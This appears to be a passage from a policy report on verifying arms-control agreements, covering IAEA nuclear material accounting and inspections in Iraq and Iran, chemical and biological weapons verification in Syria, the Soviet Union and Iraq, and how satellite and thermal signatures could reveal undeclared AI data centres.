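| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

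These are planning figures. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, so a skilled designer can build a bomb with less than 8 kg. The conversion times are short because they assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs, and because they leave out the time to transport the material and assemble the bomb.

The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites IAEA guidance that the detection time should roughly match the conversion time. The agency may accept a longer detection time in a state where it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities. But even a one-month detection time is longer than the 7 to 10 days needed to convert metal into weapon components. A well-prepared state could take plutonium metal the day after an inspection and finish the components before the next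 one. Other governments would then have only the time it takes to assemble and deliver a weapon in which to respond.

### Balancing the books

Inspectors start from the operator's accounts. The operator divides a plant into areas and records everything that enters or leaves each one. About once a year, the operator stops work, cleans out the equipment as far as possible and measures what is there. The material unaccounted for, or MUF, is then

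MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg, ships 950 kg and ends it with 247 kg. The MUF is 200 + 1,000 − 950 − 247 = 3 kg.

At a power reactor, the fuel comes in large, numbered assemblies, so inspectors can count them and expect none to be missing. At a plant that handles powders and liquids, the accounts rarely balance exactly, because some material sticks to pipes or leaves with the waste, and every measurement has an error. The MUF can even be negative, which means that inventory measurements found more plutonium than the records show. The 3 kg in the example could be a measurement error or stolen plutonium.

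A state that wanted to steal the 3 kg could report its stock truthfully and hope that inspectors would attribute the loss to measurement error. Or it could claim a closing stock of 250 kg, which would bring the MUF to zero. To catch a false figure, inspectors remeasure some of the items and compare each result with the operator's. IAEA analysts evaluate these pairs of measurements together with the MUF, as *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty* (2016) explains.

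### Measurement error at a large reprocessing plant

Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to reprocess 800 tonnes of used fuel a year. About 1% of that is plutonium, so the plant would handle about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. The IAEA has traditionally expected a plutonium balance at a reprocessing plant to have a standard deviation of about 1% of the amount processed. For a year's processing at Rokkasho, that is about 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

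If inspectors raised an alarm whenever the material unaccounted for (MUF) exceeded 132 kg, they would have a false alarm in 5% of years in which no material was taken. If a state took 8 kg, the chance of an alarm would be only 6%. It would have to take about 263 kg, or about 33 significant quantities, before the chance reached 95%.

Taking more measurements does not reduce an error that they all share. Suppose the plant measures its plutonium in 400 batches of 20 kg, each with an error of 1%, or 0.2 kg. If the errors are random, they largely cancel out, and the total is off by about 0.2 × √400 = 4 kg. But if a badly calibrated tank makes every reading 1% too high, the total is off by 80 kg. Better instruments reduce both kinds of error. Nuclear Engineering International puts the uncertainty at 1 to 10% for methods that measure radiation from outside a container, and at 0.1 to 1% for laboratory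 analysis of samples.

Operators can also calculate the material balance more often, such as every month. The plant would process about 667 kg a month, and a 1% error on that is 6.7 kg. If someone took 8 kg in one month, the chance of an alarm would rise to about a third, still with a 5% false alarm rate for each balance. But with twelve balances a year, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year with no theft would be 46%. A thief could also take 0.7 kg each month instead, which would again be hard to distinguish from measurement error.

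In 2003 Japan disclosed such a discrepancy at its older and smaller plant at Tokai, which was 206 kg of plutonium short after 25 years of operation. It later attributed most of the shortfall to causes such as waste and radioactive decay, which left 59 kg unexplained. Nobody showed that any of it had gone to a weapon, but the accounts alone could not rule that out, and 59 kg is more than seven significant quantities.

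The annual balance might not reveal the removal of 8 kg of plutonium, so inspectors also watch the routes by which it could leave. Anyone taking it would have to get it past a camera or through a sealed door. Cameras record movements in storage halls and around cranes, and instruments in the tanks track the levels of the solutions. Inspectors also measure a container once and then seal it. If the seal is intact at the next visit, they can usually accept the earlier measurement.

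The IAEA calls this unbroken record of where material is and whether anyone has touched it "continuity of knowledge". If a seal breaks or a camera fails, inspectors lose that continuity and may have to measure the material again. Cameras and seals cannot correct a mistake in the original measurement, so inspectors still need the accounts.

### How many items to check

A store may contain hundreds of sealed cans, too many to measure at every visit. Inspectors choose a random sample large enough to give a good chance of finding at least one falsified can if the state has taken a significant quantity. Let *N* be the number of items in the store, *d* the number that the state would have to falsify, and *b* the chance of missing all of them that inspectors are willing to accept. The sample size is

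*n* = *N*(1 − *b*^(1/*d*))

If inspectors measure *n* of the *N* cans, they miss any given falsified can with probability 1 − *n*/*N*. They miss all *d* falsified cans with a probability of about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*. Setting this equal to *b* and solving for *n* gives the formula.

If a state has 200 cans that each contain 1 kg of plutonium, it would have to empty eight of them and refill them with something else to obtain 8 kg, so *d* is 8. For a 90% chance of detection, *b* is 0.1, and inspectors need 200 × (1 − 0.1^(1/8)), or about 50 checks. For a 50% chance, they need only about 17.

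The formula is an approximation because removing a can from the pool slightly changes the odds for the others. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, compare it with the exact calculation. The difference is small in this example. The exact chance that 50 checks miss all eight cans is 9.5%, slightly below the 10% that inspectors accepted.

The formula also assumes that every can contains the same amount and that the state empties as few as possible. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans* examines what happens if the amounts vary. If four of the cans held 2 kg each, a state could get its 8 kg from those four, and inspectors would need 88 checks to keep the chance of detection at 90%.

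A state could also get the same 8 kg by removing 40 grams from each of the 200 cans. Every can the inspectors picked would then be short, but only by 4%. A portable detector with a 5% error could easily miss that, whereas a laboratory with a 0.5% error would almost certainly find it. Inspectors therefore make many quick measurements to find empty cans and send a few samples to a laboratory to find small losses.

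Inspectors must also make sure that the state does not borrow material from another plant to hide a shortage during their visit. One way to do this is to inspect both plants at the same time.

### Iraq's hidden programme

All this work concerns declared material. Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and in the 1980s IAEA inspectors visited its Tuwaitha nuclear centre near Baghdad about twice a year. They checked the fuel for its research reactors and found nothing missing. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were trying to enrich uranium for weapons in buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors did not visit and at sites Iraq had not declared.

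Iraq's main enrichment method used large magnets to bend a beam of uranium atoms, which separated out the lighter uranium-235 because it follows a tighter curve. The United States had used this method during the Second World War and then given it up as inefficient, so few foreign analysts were looking for it. American intelligence did not learn the purpose of the largest plant, at Tarmiya, until after the Gulf War of 1991.

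In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council ordered it to disclose its nuclear programme and admit inspectors everywhere. Information from an Iraqi defector and satellite photographs helped the inspectors find the enrichment equipment. On 28 June, near Fallujah, Iraqi guards fired warning shots while the inspectors photographed trucks driving away with magnets used for enrichment. The following month Iraq admitted that it had been enriching uranium. It had produced far less than a significant quantity. Iraq hid other work for longer, including its biological weapons programme.

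The declared material had also been less secure than it appeared. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq secretly planned to extract highly enriched uranium from its reactor fuel and make a bomb by April 1991. IAEA inspectors visited in November 1990 and found all the fuel in place. But inspections were about six months apart, so Iraq could have taken the fuel after one visit and done much of the work before the next. Allied bombing, which began in January 1991, ended the plan. The IAEA did not learn of the plan until 1995.

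### The Additional Protocol

Safeguards agreements with states such as Iraq already covered all nuclear material in peaceful use, whether or not the state had declared it, but inspectors had mostly checked whether the declarations were correct. After the discovery of Iraq's undeclared nuclear programme, the IAEA also set out to check whether declarations were complete. In 1993 it began a review called Programme 93+2, which led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that states can choose to accept.

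A state with an Additional Protocol must report on its uranium mines, its manufacture of centrifuges and other nuclear equipment, and every building on its nuclear sites. Inspectors can visit these places with 24 hours' notice in most cases, and sometimes with only two hours' notice if they are already on the site. They can also ask to visit other locations to take samples. The state may still restrict what they see to protect commercial or military secrets, and the IAEA cannot search a country at will. According to an IAEA brochure from about 2021, 136 states had a protocol in force, more than two-thirds of those with safeguards agreements.

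If a state has accepted the protocol and the IAEA finds no sign of diversion or undeclared work, the agency can conclude that all nuclear material in the state remains in peaceful use. It first reached this conclusion for a state in 1999. After reaching it, the agency can inspect some of the state's declared facilities less often and spend more effort on harder cases. If the conclusion is wrong, however, the agency will have reduced inspections in a state that needs more of them.

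### Dust on the walls

Nuclear work releases tiny particles, and some of them stick to walls and equipment for years. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloth and send the cloth to laboratories. A uranium oxide particle one thousandth of a millimetre across contains more than ten billion uranium atoms, enough for an instrument to measure its share of uranium-235. Analysts examine particles individually because averaging over the whole sample would hide a few highly enriched ones. If a plant has declared only 5% enrichment and a particle is enriched to 60%, the operator has to explain the difference.

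Particles can also show when someone separated plutonium. The isotope plutonium-241 slowly decays into americium, about 5% of it after one year and 9% after two. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the ratio of americium to plutonium-241 shows how long ago the plutonium was separated. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990. The samples that inspectors took at its reprocessing plant contained plutonium of several different ages, so it must have separated plutonium more than once.

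Swabs can also raise false alarms. In 2003 inspectors found highly enriched uranium particles in Iran, which said they had arrived on imported second-hand centrifuge parts. After studying parts from Pakistan, the IAEA concluded that this was true of most of the particles. In 2019 inspectors sampled Turquzabad, a warehouse in Tehran that Iran had emptied, and found processed uranium. The IAEA did not consider Iran's explanation credible. Inspectors could take these samples only after learning about the warehouse and gaining access to it.

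### Satellite images and acquisition paths

Satellite images can help inspectors decide where to ask for access. Analysts look for buildings with an unusual electricity supply, heavy security or ventilation, and compare what they see with the state's declarations. An enrichment plant can be small and does not need a tall chimney or a river for cooling, so it is much easier to hide than a large reactor. Iran is building a tunnel complex under Mount Kolang Gaz La, near Natanz. The IAEA had never inspected it as of the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, September 26, 2025* (2025), which cites analysts who put its halls 80 to 100 metres underground. Iran announced a centrifuge assembly plant there in 2020, but the halls could also hold enrichment equipment or a uranium store. Satellite images can show the tunnel entrances but not what the halls contain.

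The IAEA uses acquisition path analysis to look for gaps in its coverage of a state. Its analysts map every technically plausible series of steps by which the state could obtain one significant quantity of nuclear material in metal form. For example, a state could divert used fuel from a declared reactor, secretly reprocess it at a declared facility, and turn the plutonium into metal at an undeclared site. The analysts consider what the state could do and how fast, without judging whether it wants to.

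Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors have a 90% chance of detecting the first of these steps, 50% for the second and 10% for the third. If the chances are independent, the state would have a 4.5% chance of completing the path unnoticed. Now suppose the same state could instead mine, convert and enrich uranium entirely at undeclared sites, where the chances of detection are 10%, 10% and 20%. It would have a 65% chance of going unnoticed.

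A state that wanted a bomb would prefer the second path, through undeclared sites, so raising the chance of detecting missing fuel from 90% to 95% would do nothing to stop it. Raising the chance of finding a secret enrichment plant from 20% to 50% would reduce its chance of success from 65% to about 41%. Real probabilities for undeclared sites are largely guesses, but the calculation still shows where another inspector would make little difference. Detection must also come before the state finishes the last step.

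### What inspectors lost in Iran

Iran had applied the Additional Protocol provisionally but stopped in February 2021. Inspectors could no longer visit the workshops where it made centrifuges, but they continued to check its declared enrichment plants, almost daily by 2025. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared material and activities at several undeclared locations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed three of its nuclear sites. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month, and Iran suspended cooperation in July.

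According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), Iran had about 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% when the attacks began. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it, and the agency estimated the rest from operating records. The unverified 8 kg contained at most 4.8 kg of uranium-235, about a fifth of a significant quantity. Since the attacks began, inspectors have been unable to verify any of the 440.9 kg, which contains up to 265 kg of uranium-235, or about ten and a half significant quantities. Enriching uranium from 60% to 90% takes about 1% of the work needed to enrich natural uranium to 90%, by the usual measure of enrichment effort.

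Iran also had about 8,600 kg of less enriched uranium in the same gaseous compound, uranium hexafluoride. This stock was much larger, but it would have needed more enrichment before it was useful for a bomb.

Iran's 60% enriched uranium would fill about 130 litres as a solid, less than an ordinary bathtub, although Iran has to spread it among small containers to avoid a chain reaction. A satellite image can show a truck leaving a tunnel, but not whether a few of these containers are on board.

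In September 2025 the IAEA and Iran agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. By November inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant, the Tehran Research Reactor and three other undamaged facilities in Tehran, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. Iran did not let them into the bombed sites. It cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's Board passed another resolution against Iran. A second American and Israeli campaign began on 28 February 2026.

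By June 2026, the IAEA had regained access to only one of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities, Bushehr, since the new attacks. The agency counts 13 facilities that the 2025 strikes did not affect, so bomb damage cannot explain most of the refusals. Iran argues more broadly that it cannot safely allow normal inspections while the United States threatens more attacks.

Inspectors can learn little from a declaration without access to the site, as Iran's newest enrichment plant shows. Iran told the IAEA about the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) reports that by November 2026 they had never seen the plant and did not know exactly where it was. Diplomats suspect that it is in the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 60%. In February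 2026 the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic at the tunnel entrance in commercial satellite images and asked to inspect the tunnels, but Iran refused.

### The position in late 2026

In June 2026 Presidents Trump and Pezeshkian signed a memorandum that called for Iran to dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision as part of a final deal. Trump declared it over on 8 July, according to an unofficial Persian text of the IAEA's November report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak. On 9 September the IAEA Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Russia and China voted against and can veto any Security Council action, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

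The IAEA "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", according to the November report quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. This does not mean inspectors have found a diversion. In June, IAEA director general Rafael Grossi described a "widespread impression" that the stockpile was still near Isfahan, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. In October, he said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild its damaged plants, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. This is some reassurance about large, known sites, but much less about a small undeclared workshop, particularly since nobody outside Iran has checked its stock of centrifuges since 2021.

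The IAEA's goal is to keep this delay to one month for this kind of uranium, but by November 2026 it had reached about 17 months. If Iran had all the equipment ready, it would need one to three weeks to make bomb components once the uranium was in the right form. The bombing probably damaged some of that equipment, so Iran may need longer, but inspectors cannot measure how much longer from outside.

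Iran says it will not admit inspectors to the damaged sites until the war has ended for good and the United States has met its conditions. It also fears that the United States could use inspectors' findings to choose targets. In November Washington offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, and Iran said this might tempt inspectors to spy, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Grossi promised that his inspectors would try to protect confidential information. Iran's fear is understandable because both campaigns of attacks followed critical IAEA findings. But this timing does not show that inspectors supplied any targets, and the main plants were publicly known long before 2025. ABNA's *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, an Iranian account hostile to the United States, Britain, France and Germany, reports that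 the four countries say no technical obstacle prevents inspections of the damaged sites.

To restore continuity of knowledge, Iran would first have to report where its material is and in what condition. Inspectors would then have to find the containers, measure their contents and compare the total with the last balance before the war. One significant quantity is about 42 kg of uranium at 60% enrichment, less than a tenth of the missing stock. If a tenth of that stock were buried under rubble or had leaked from broken containers, inspectors might be unable to tell the loss from a diversion large enough for a bomb.

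## Chemical and biological weapons, where banned and permitted plants look alike

A particle of highly enriched uranium on a wall can reveal what a nuclear plant has been doing. Chemical and biological plants often leave no such clue, because the same equipment can make permitted and banned products. War on the Rocks points out that a fermenter, a tank for growing microbes, may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. Even a satellite photograph of the building and an inspector's visit to the tank may not establish what the tank is for.

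### Distinguishability and integration

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe compare 24 military technologies to explain why states have managed to limit some and not others. They score each technology on distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell its military use from its civilian use, and integration, which is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Distinguishability is high if the weapon looks different from its civilian counterpart, factories make it differently, armed forces keep it in different places, and converting civilian equipment takes a long time.

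Monitors have to look more closely when distinguishability is low, but a close look is riskier for the host when integration is high, because inspectors may learn about other weapons or valuable industrial processes. The table gives some of the results.

| | Military use easy to distinguish | Military use hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Few other uses** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with various kinds of monitoring | Nuclear material, chemical weapons: agreements with intrusive inspections |
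| **Many other uses** | Warships, military aircraft: agreements monitored from outside or with restricted inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones, biotechnology: no agreement, or one without verification |

A technology can move from one category to another. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. American satellites had already found the main Soviet space launch sites, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch facilities for missiles and space flights. The United States asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s Soviet missiles stood in silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from open pads. The United States stopped asking for inspections. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this mainly to the change in the rockets, whereas other researchers credit better satellites. The rockets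 changed and the satellites improved in the same years, so their effects are hard to separate.

### Declarations and routine inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, bans the development, production, possession and use of chemical weapons. Its members must declare any stocks and weapons plants and destroy them in the presence of inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. They must also declare civilian plants that handle certain chemicals.

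The convention sorts these chemicals into three lists, mostly by how much civilian use they have. Sarin, a nerve agent, has almost none. Thiodiglycol is used in inks and dyes but is also an ingredient of mustard gas. Plastics manufacturers use enormous quantities of phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War. A plant that makes or uses more than one tonne of thiodiglycol a year must be declared, but it is open to routine inspection only above ten tonnes.

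On a routine visit, inspectors compare the plant's records and equipment with its declaration, and they can take samples to look for chemicals that should not be there. The American Chemical Society describes these visits as cooperative. It counts more than 5,500 inspections of all kinds between April 1997 and June 2014, covering more than 2,000 of over 5,000 declared industrial sites. That is about 40% of the sites in 17 years, or a little over 2% a year. Inspectors visit the most sensitive plants more often than this average suggests, but an ordinary chemical plant could expect to wait many years for its first inspection.

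### The challenge inspection that nobody has requested

The convention provides challenge inspections for suspicious activity outside the declarations. Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any place on another member's territory, declared or not, and the other member has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours if three-quarters of its 41 members, or 31, vote to do so. Under the nuclear test ban treaty, an inspection goes ahead only if 30 of 51 council members vote for it, so 22 members can block one by not voting in favor.

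The host can still limit what inspectors see. The Chemical Weapons Convention obliges it to make "every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance" but allows it to protect sensitive installations and information. The host may cover equipment or let inspectors enter only some of the rooms, chosen at random. About five days can pass between the first notice and the inspectors' entry, although they can watch the exits for much of that period. That may be enough time to remove documents and munitions, but removing every chemical trace from pipes and concrete is much harder.

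No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, and no request has become public since. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations in the early years but never requested an inspection. A government requesting one has to name a place, which may expose the spy or intercepted message that led to it. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused government can claim that they have cleared it. It can also request an inspection in return.

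*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one in April 2018 instead of bombing three Syrian sites, a week after a chemical attack on the town of Douma. A request would have been easier to defend in law than the strikes. An inspection probably would not have exposed much, because OPCW inspectors had visited one of the three sites, the Barzah research centre, twice in 2017 and reported no forbidden activity. Inspectors might have learned more elsewhere, but the allies would have needed to know where to send them.

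Governments have preferred to investigate the use of chemical weapons, which leaves victims and fragments as evidence. According to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* (2026), OPCW investigators had identified those responsible for seven attacks in Syria by January 2026. In November 2026 Britain accused Russia of using riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine, which the convention forbids. Britain's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* asked the OPCW to identify those responsible as the next step.

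### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus and under threat of American air strikes. It declared 26 sites and about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped remove and destroy.

OPCW specialists then checked whether the declaration was complete by interviewing Syrian officials, studying records and taking samples. Some samples contained traces of chemical agents that the declaration did not explain. Syria amended the declaration several times, but its new answers often raised further questions. Since 2014 the OPCW has listed 26 unresolved issues. While Bashar al-Assad ruled, inspectors could establish that the declaration was incomplete, but seldom what was missing or where it was.

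Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors in. By January 2026 they had visited 19 locations, interviewed former chemical weapons experts, and collected six samples and more than 6,000 documents, according to Global Issues' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction* (2026). Only four of the 19 had been on the original list. The OPCW had information about more than 100 other places that might have belonged to the programme, so its teams had reached about 15% of them.

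The Associated Press (2026) reported that inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several high-priority locations in May 2026. Syria's representative at the OPCW reported more than 70 munitions, along with ingredients for sarin and equipment for mixing and storing chemicals. Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog* reports that the government added a production plant and two storage sites to its declaration in June. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs. Defence24 notes that these bombs were empty, so destroying them did not account for any of the missing chemicals.

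The OPCW considered seven of the 26 issues resolved. The other 19 involve "large quantities of potentially undeclared and/or unverified chemical warfare agents and chemical munitions" (OPCW, 2026). In early November a team identified more equipment that had probably served to make or use chemical weapons, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. By then Syria had handed over an archive that its foreign minister put at 100,000 documents and another minister at 100,000 pages. Land mines, ruined buildings and destroyed records still slow the search.

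The convention's inspection rules stayed the same between 2014 and 2026. Inspectors found more because the people who now controlled the sites, archives and access to former staff were willing to help.

### A biological ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and possession of germs and toxins as weapons. *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026) reports that 189 countries have accepted the convention, but no independent body inspects them. A state that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

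The negotiators did not believe inspections would work, and the Soviet Union opposed them in any case. Western governments also thought they were giving up little. The United States had renounced its biological weapons in 1969, without waiting for a treaty, because its military planners saw limited use for them. Few people in either government expected biotechnology to advance as it did.

In 1995 member states began negotiating a protocol to add the missing checks. The 2001 draft would have required them to declare their biodefence programmes, laboratories for the most dangerous germs, and many vaccine plants and other facilities. A new organisation would have made short visits to randomly chosen declared sites, where the host would have decided how much the visitors saw. It could also have investigated suspicious disease outbreaks and suspected weapons facilities.

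In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. American officials said it would endanger commercial secrets and biodefence work without letting inspectors detect violations. War on the Rocks attributes the failure partly to a dispute over export controls as well. The objection about detection had some force, because a visitor who found a vaccine plant making vaccine would have learned little about what it had made the month before. But a state that hid a plant or lied about one would have risked other evidence contradicting its declaration. Such contradictions exposed the problems with Syria's chemical declaration.

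Vaynman and Volpe give chemical and modern biological weapons the same scores on the two variables in their theory: both are hard to distinguish from civilian technology, and both have few military roles and are closely related to large civilian industries. Yet they place chemical weapons among the technologies that states can agree to inspect and biological weapons in a "dead zone" where agreements usually fail. The two variables alone therefore cannot explain why only the chemical treaty has inspectors.

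Quantity probably accounts for part of the difference. A chemical arsenal requires tonnes of ingredients, and making it leaves residues that survive cleaning. Microbes multiply, so a government can keep a small sample and postpone production until it wants a weapon, and steam can sterilise the tank afterwards. Existing stockpiles also mattered, because in the 1990s the United States and Russia still had tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons and each wanted to see the other's destroyed. Vaynman and Volpe mention that chemical companies pressed to limit the inspections to protect their trade secrets, but the inspections went ahead.

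Vaynman and Volpe expect artificial intelligence to fall into the dead zone too, because military AI systems will probably resemble civilian ones. The assessment in War on the Rocks is more tentative about computing hardware, since a large training cluster is at least a visible industrial installation.

Talks on the biological convention resumed in a working group that covers seven subjects, including compliance and verification. After its August 2026 session, the group had five negotiating days left to finish its report, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing* (2026). Delegates had made progress on a body to review new science but still disagreed over controls on the transfer of biological materials. The group can only make recommendations to a review conference in 2027, so any inspection system is still years away.

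### The Soviet programme and its defectors

Soon after signing the 1972 convention, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed medicines and vaccines and did make some. This civilian work gave it a legitimate reason to own fermenters and secure laboratories.

In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. American analysts suspected a leak from a military compound in the city. Satellite photographs showed the compound but could not show what the army was growing there. In the 1990s a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip that extended from the compound in the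 direction the wind blew on one particular day.

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and gave the first detailed insider account. He described work on plague and the use of civilian institutes as cover. The British and American governments confronted the Soviet leadership in private, and in January 1991 experts from both countries visited four Biopreparat sites. They saw equipment that was hard to reconcile with medical research, but their hosts had cleaned up the sites and denied everything. The visitors left convinced that Pasechnik was right, though they had no evidence that would have proved it to anyone else.

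One of the hosts was Kanatjan Alibekov, the organisation's deputy head. He moved to the United States in 1992, changed his name to Ken Alibek, and described the programme's scale and the effort to deceive the visitors. That same year, President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the programme had existed and ordered it closed. Foreign inspectors never gained access to Russia's military biological institutes, and the United States still accuses Russia of having an offensive programme.

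The visits helped somewhat because the experts knew from Pasechnik's testimony where to go and what to ask. But neither years of satellite surveillance nor even a tour of the laboratories settled the matter.

### Iraq's growth medium

When a plant has no clear signature, monitors can count what goes into it and question the people who worked there. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) did both in Iraq. The Security Council created it in 1991 to eliminate Iraq's biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles, while the IAEA handled the nuclear programme.

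Iraq at first admitted only to a small research effort. It said this had produced just ten basic research papers on three kinds of bacteria, according to an account quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. UNSCOM inspectors visited Al Hakam, a plant in the desert with large fermenters. The Iraqis said it made animal feed, and nothing in the building proved otherwise.

Late in 1994, UNSCOM turned its attention to Iraq's supply of growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply. Iraq made little of it and imported most of what it had, which left records such as orders and invoices. That December, the commission asked several governments for records of sales. Israel supplied copies of documents for ten tons from the British company Oxoid, according to intelligence experts cited by the Jewish Telegraphic Agency.

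The Middle East Policy Council puts Iraq's suspicious imports of growth medium at 39 tons, in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. Iraq said the shipment was for diagnosing disease in hospital laboratories. Hospitals normally buy medium in packs of 100 to 500 grams, because it spoils soon after opening, and all of Iraq's hospitals together used less than 200 kilograms a year. At that rate, the shipment would have lasted them nearly two centuries.

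The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* reports that UNSCOM's monitoring team found 22 tonnes unused at several sites. It gives total imports before 1991 as 42 tonnes, not 39, which would leave 20 tonnes missing. The lower figure leaves 17 tonnes missing, the amount Down To Earth's *Unveiling the horrors* (1995) reported as in question that summer. Either missing amount is about a hundred times what the hospitals used in a year, so the discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion.

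*Iraq's Biological Weapons Program* reports that Iraq explained the purchases with documents that turned out to be forged. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted it had used the medium to grow biological agents. It later put the output at 30,000 litres in concentrated form. UNSCOM thought the true figures for anthrax and botulinum toxin could be two to four times higher, according to *The Nature and Amounts of Iraq's Stored BW Material Remain Unresolved*.

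In July Iraq still denied having put any of this into weapons. In August Hussein Kamal, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Fearing what he would reveal, the government handed UNSCOM a large cache of documents and admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads. In October the commission told the Security Council that much of the new information contradicted Iraq's earlier declarations, and that it had also had to revise some of its own assessments (UN, 1995).

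By counting growth medium, inspectors proved that Iraq had a programme, but they could not establish how many weapons were left because they did not know how much agent each batch had yielded or how much Iraq had destroyed. In 1999 the commission said it could not draw up a material balance for biological weapons because there was "no firm basis for either side of such a balance" (UN, 1999).

Iraq was also an unusually favourable case for this method because it had a small biotechnology industry and bought its medium from foreign companies that kept records. In a country whose drug makers used 1,000 tonnes a year, a missing 17 tonnes would be less than 2% of the total, and ordinary errors in stocktaking could hide it.

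Defectors can mislead monitors too. In 1999 an Iraqi engineer, later known by the code name Curveball, sought asylum in Germany and told intelligence officers there that Iraq was making biological weapons in trucks. American agencies relied mostly on German reports of his interviews. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the story to the Security Council as part of the case for war. Search teams found no biological weapons after the invasion, and in 2011 the engineer admitted that he had made up the trucks. The later evidence was much closer to what Hussein Kamal had told UN officials in 1995, that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons.

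## Finding undeclared AI data centres

The chips in a large AI data centre turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which the operator has to remove. A site with 10,000 H100s produces about 10 megawatts of heat, as much as 5,000 household fan heaters. The cooling equipment is bulky and usually stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it.

An agreement on AI training would probably require its parties to declare their large data centres so that inspectors could visit them. Undeclared sites would be harder to deal with, as in Iraq and Iran, because monitors would have to find them first. A small data centre can look like any other building with air conditioning, so monitors need to know how large one must be before they can identify it by its outward signs.

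### What a data centre shows from outside

Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, maps large AI data centres from public sources. Its *Methodology* describes three features that together distinguish them from warehouses and factories. Rectangular cooling units with fans on top sit on the roof or around the building. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in a row alongside, sometimes with visible exhaust stacks. A nearby substation connects the site to the electricity grid. In the United States, the substation usually looks like a grey slab covered with boxes and cables, while in China it is often inside a building with cables coming out.

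Construction is visible earlier. Free and frequent images from the European satellite Sentinel-2 are too coarse to show a fan, but they show cleared land and new roofs. Because companies build these sites over months or years, analysts can follow the work and notice when it stops. Epoch used a satellite image to illustrate a pause in construction of the second phase of Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin.

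Infrared cameras can help show whether a finished site is running. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, suggests looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day, since the chips run constantly. DataCentreNews UK reports that SatVu, which sells thermal satellite images, says it can take them day and night at a resolution of 3.5 metres. If so, a 100-metre-long building would span nearly 30 pixels.

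A data centre uses electricity steadily, whereas most commercial buildings use much more by day than at night. It also needs builders, suppliers and technicians, any of whom might reveal its existence.

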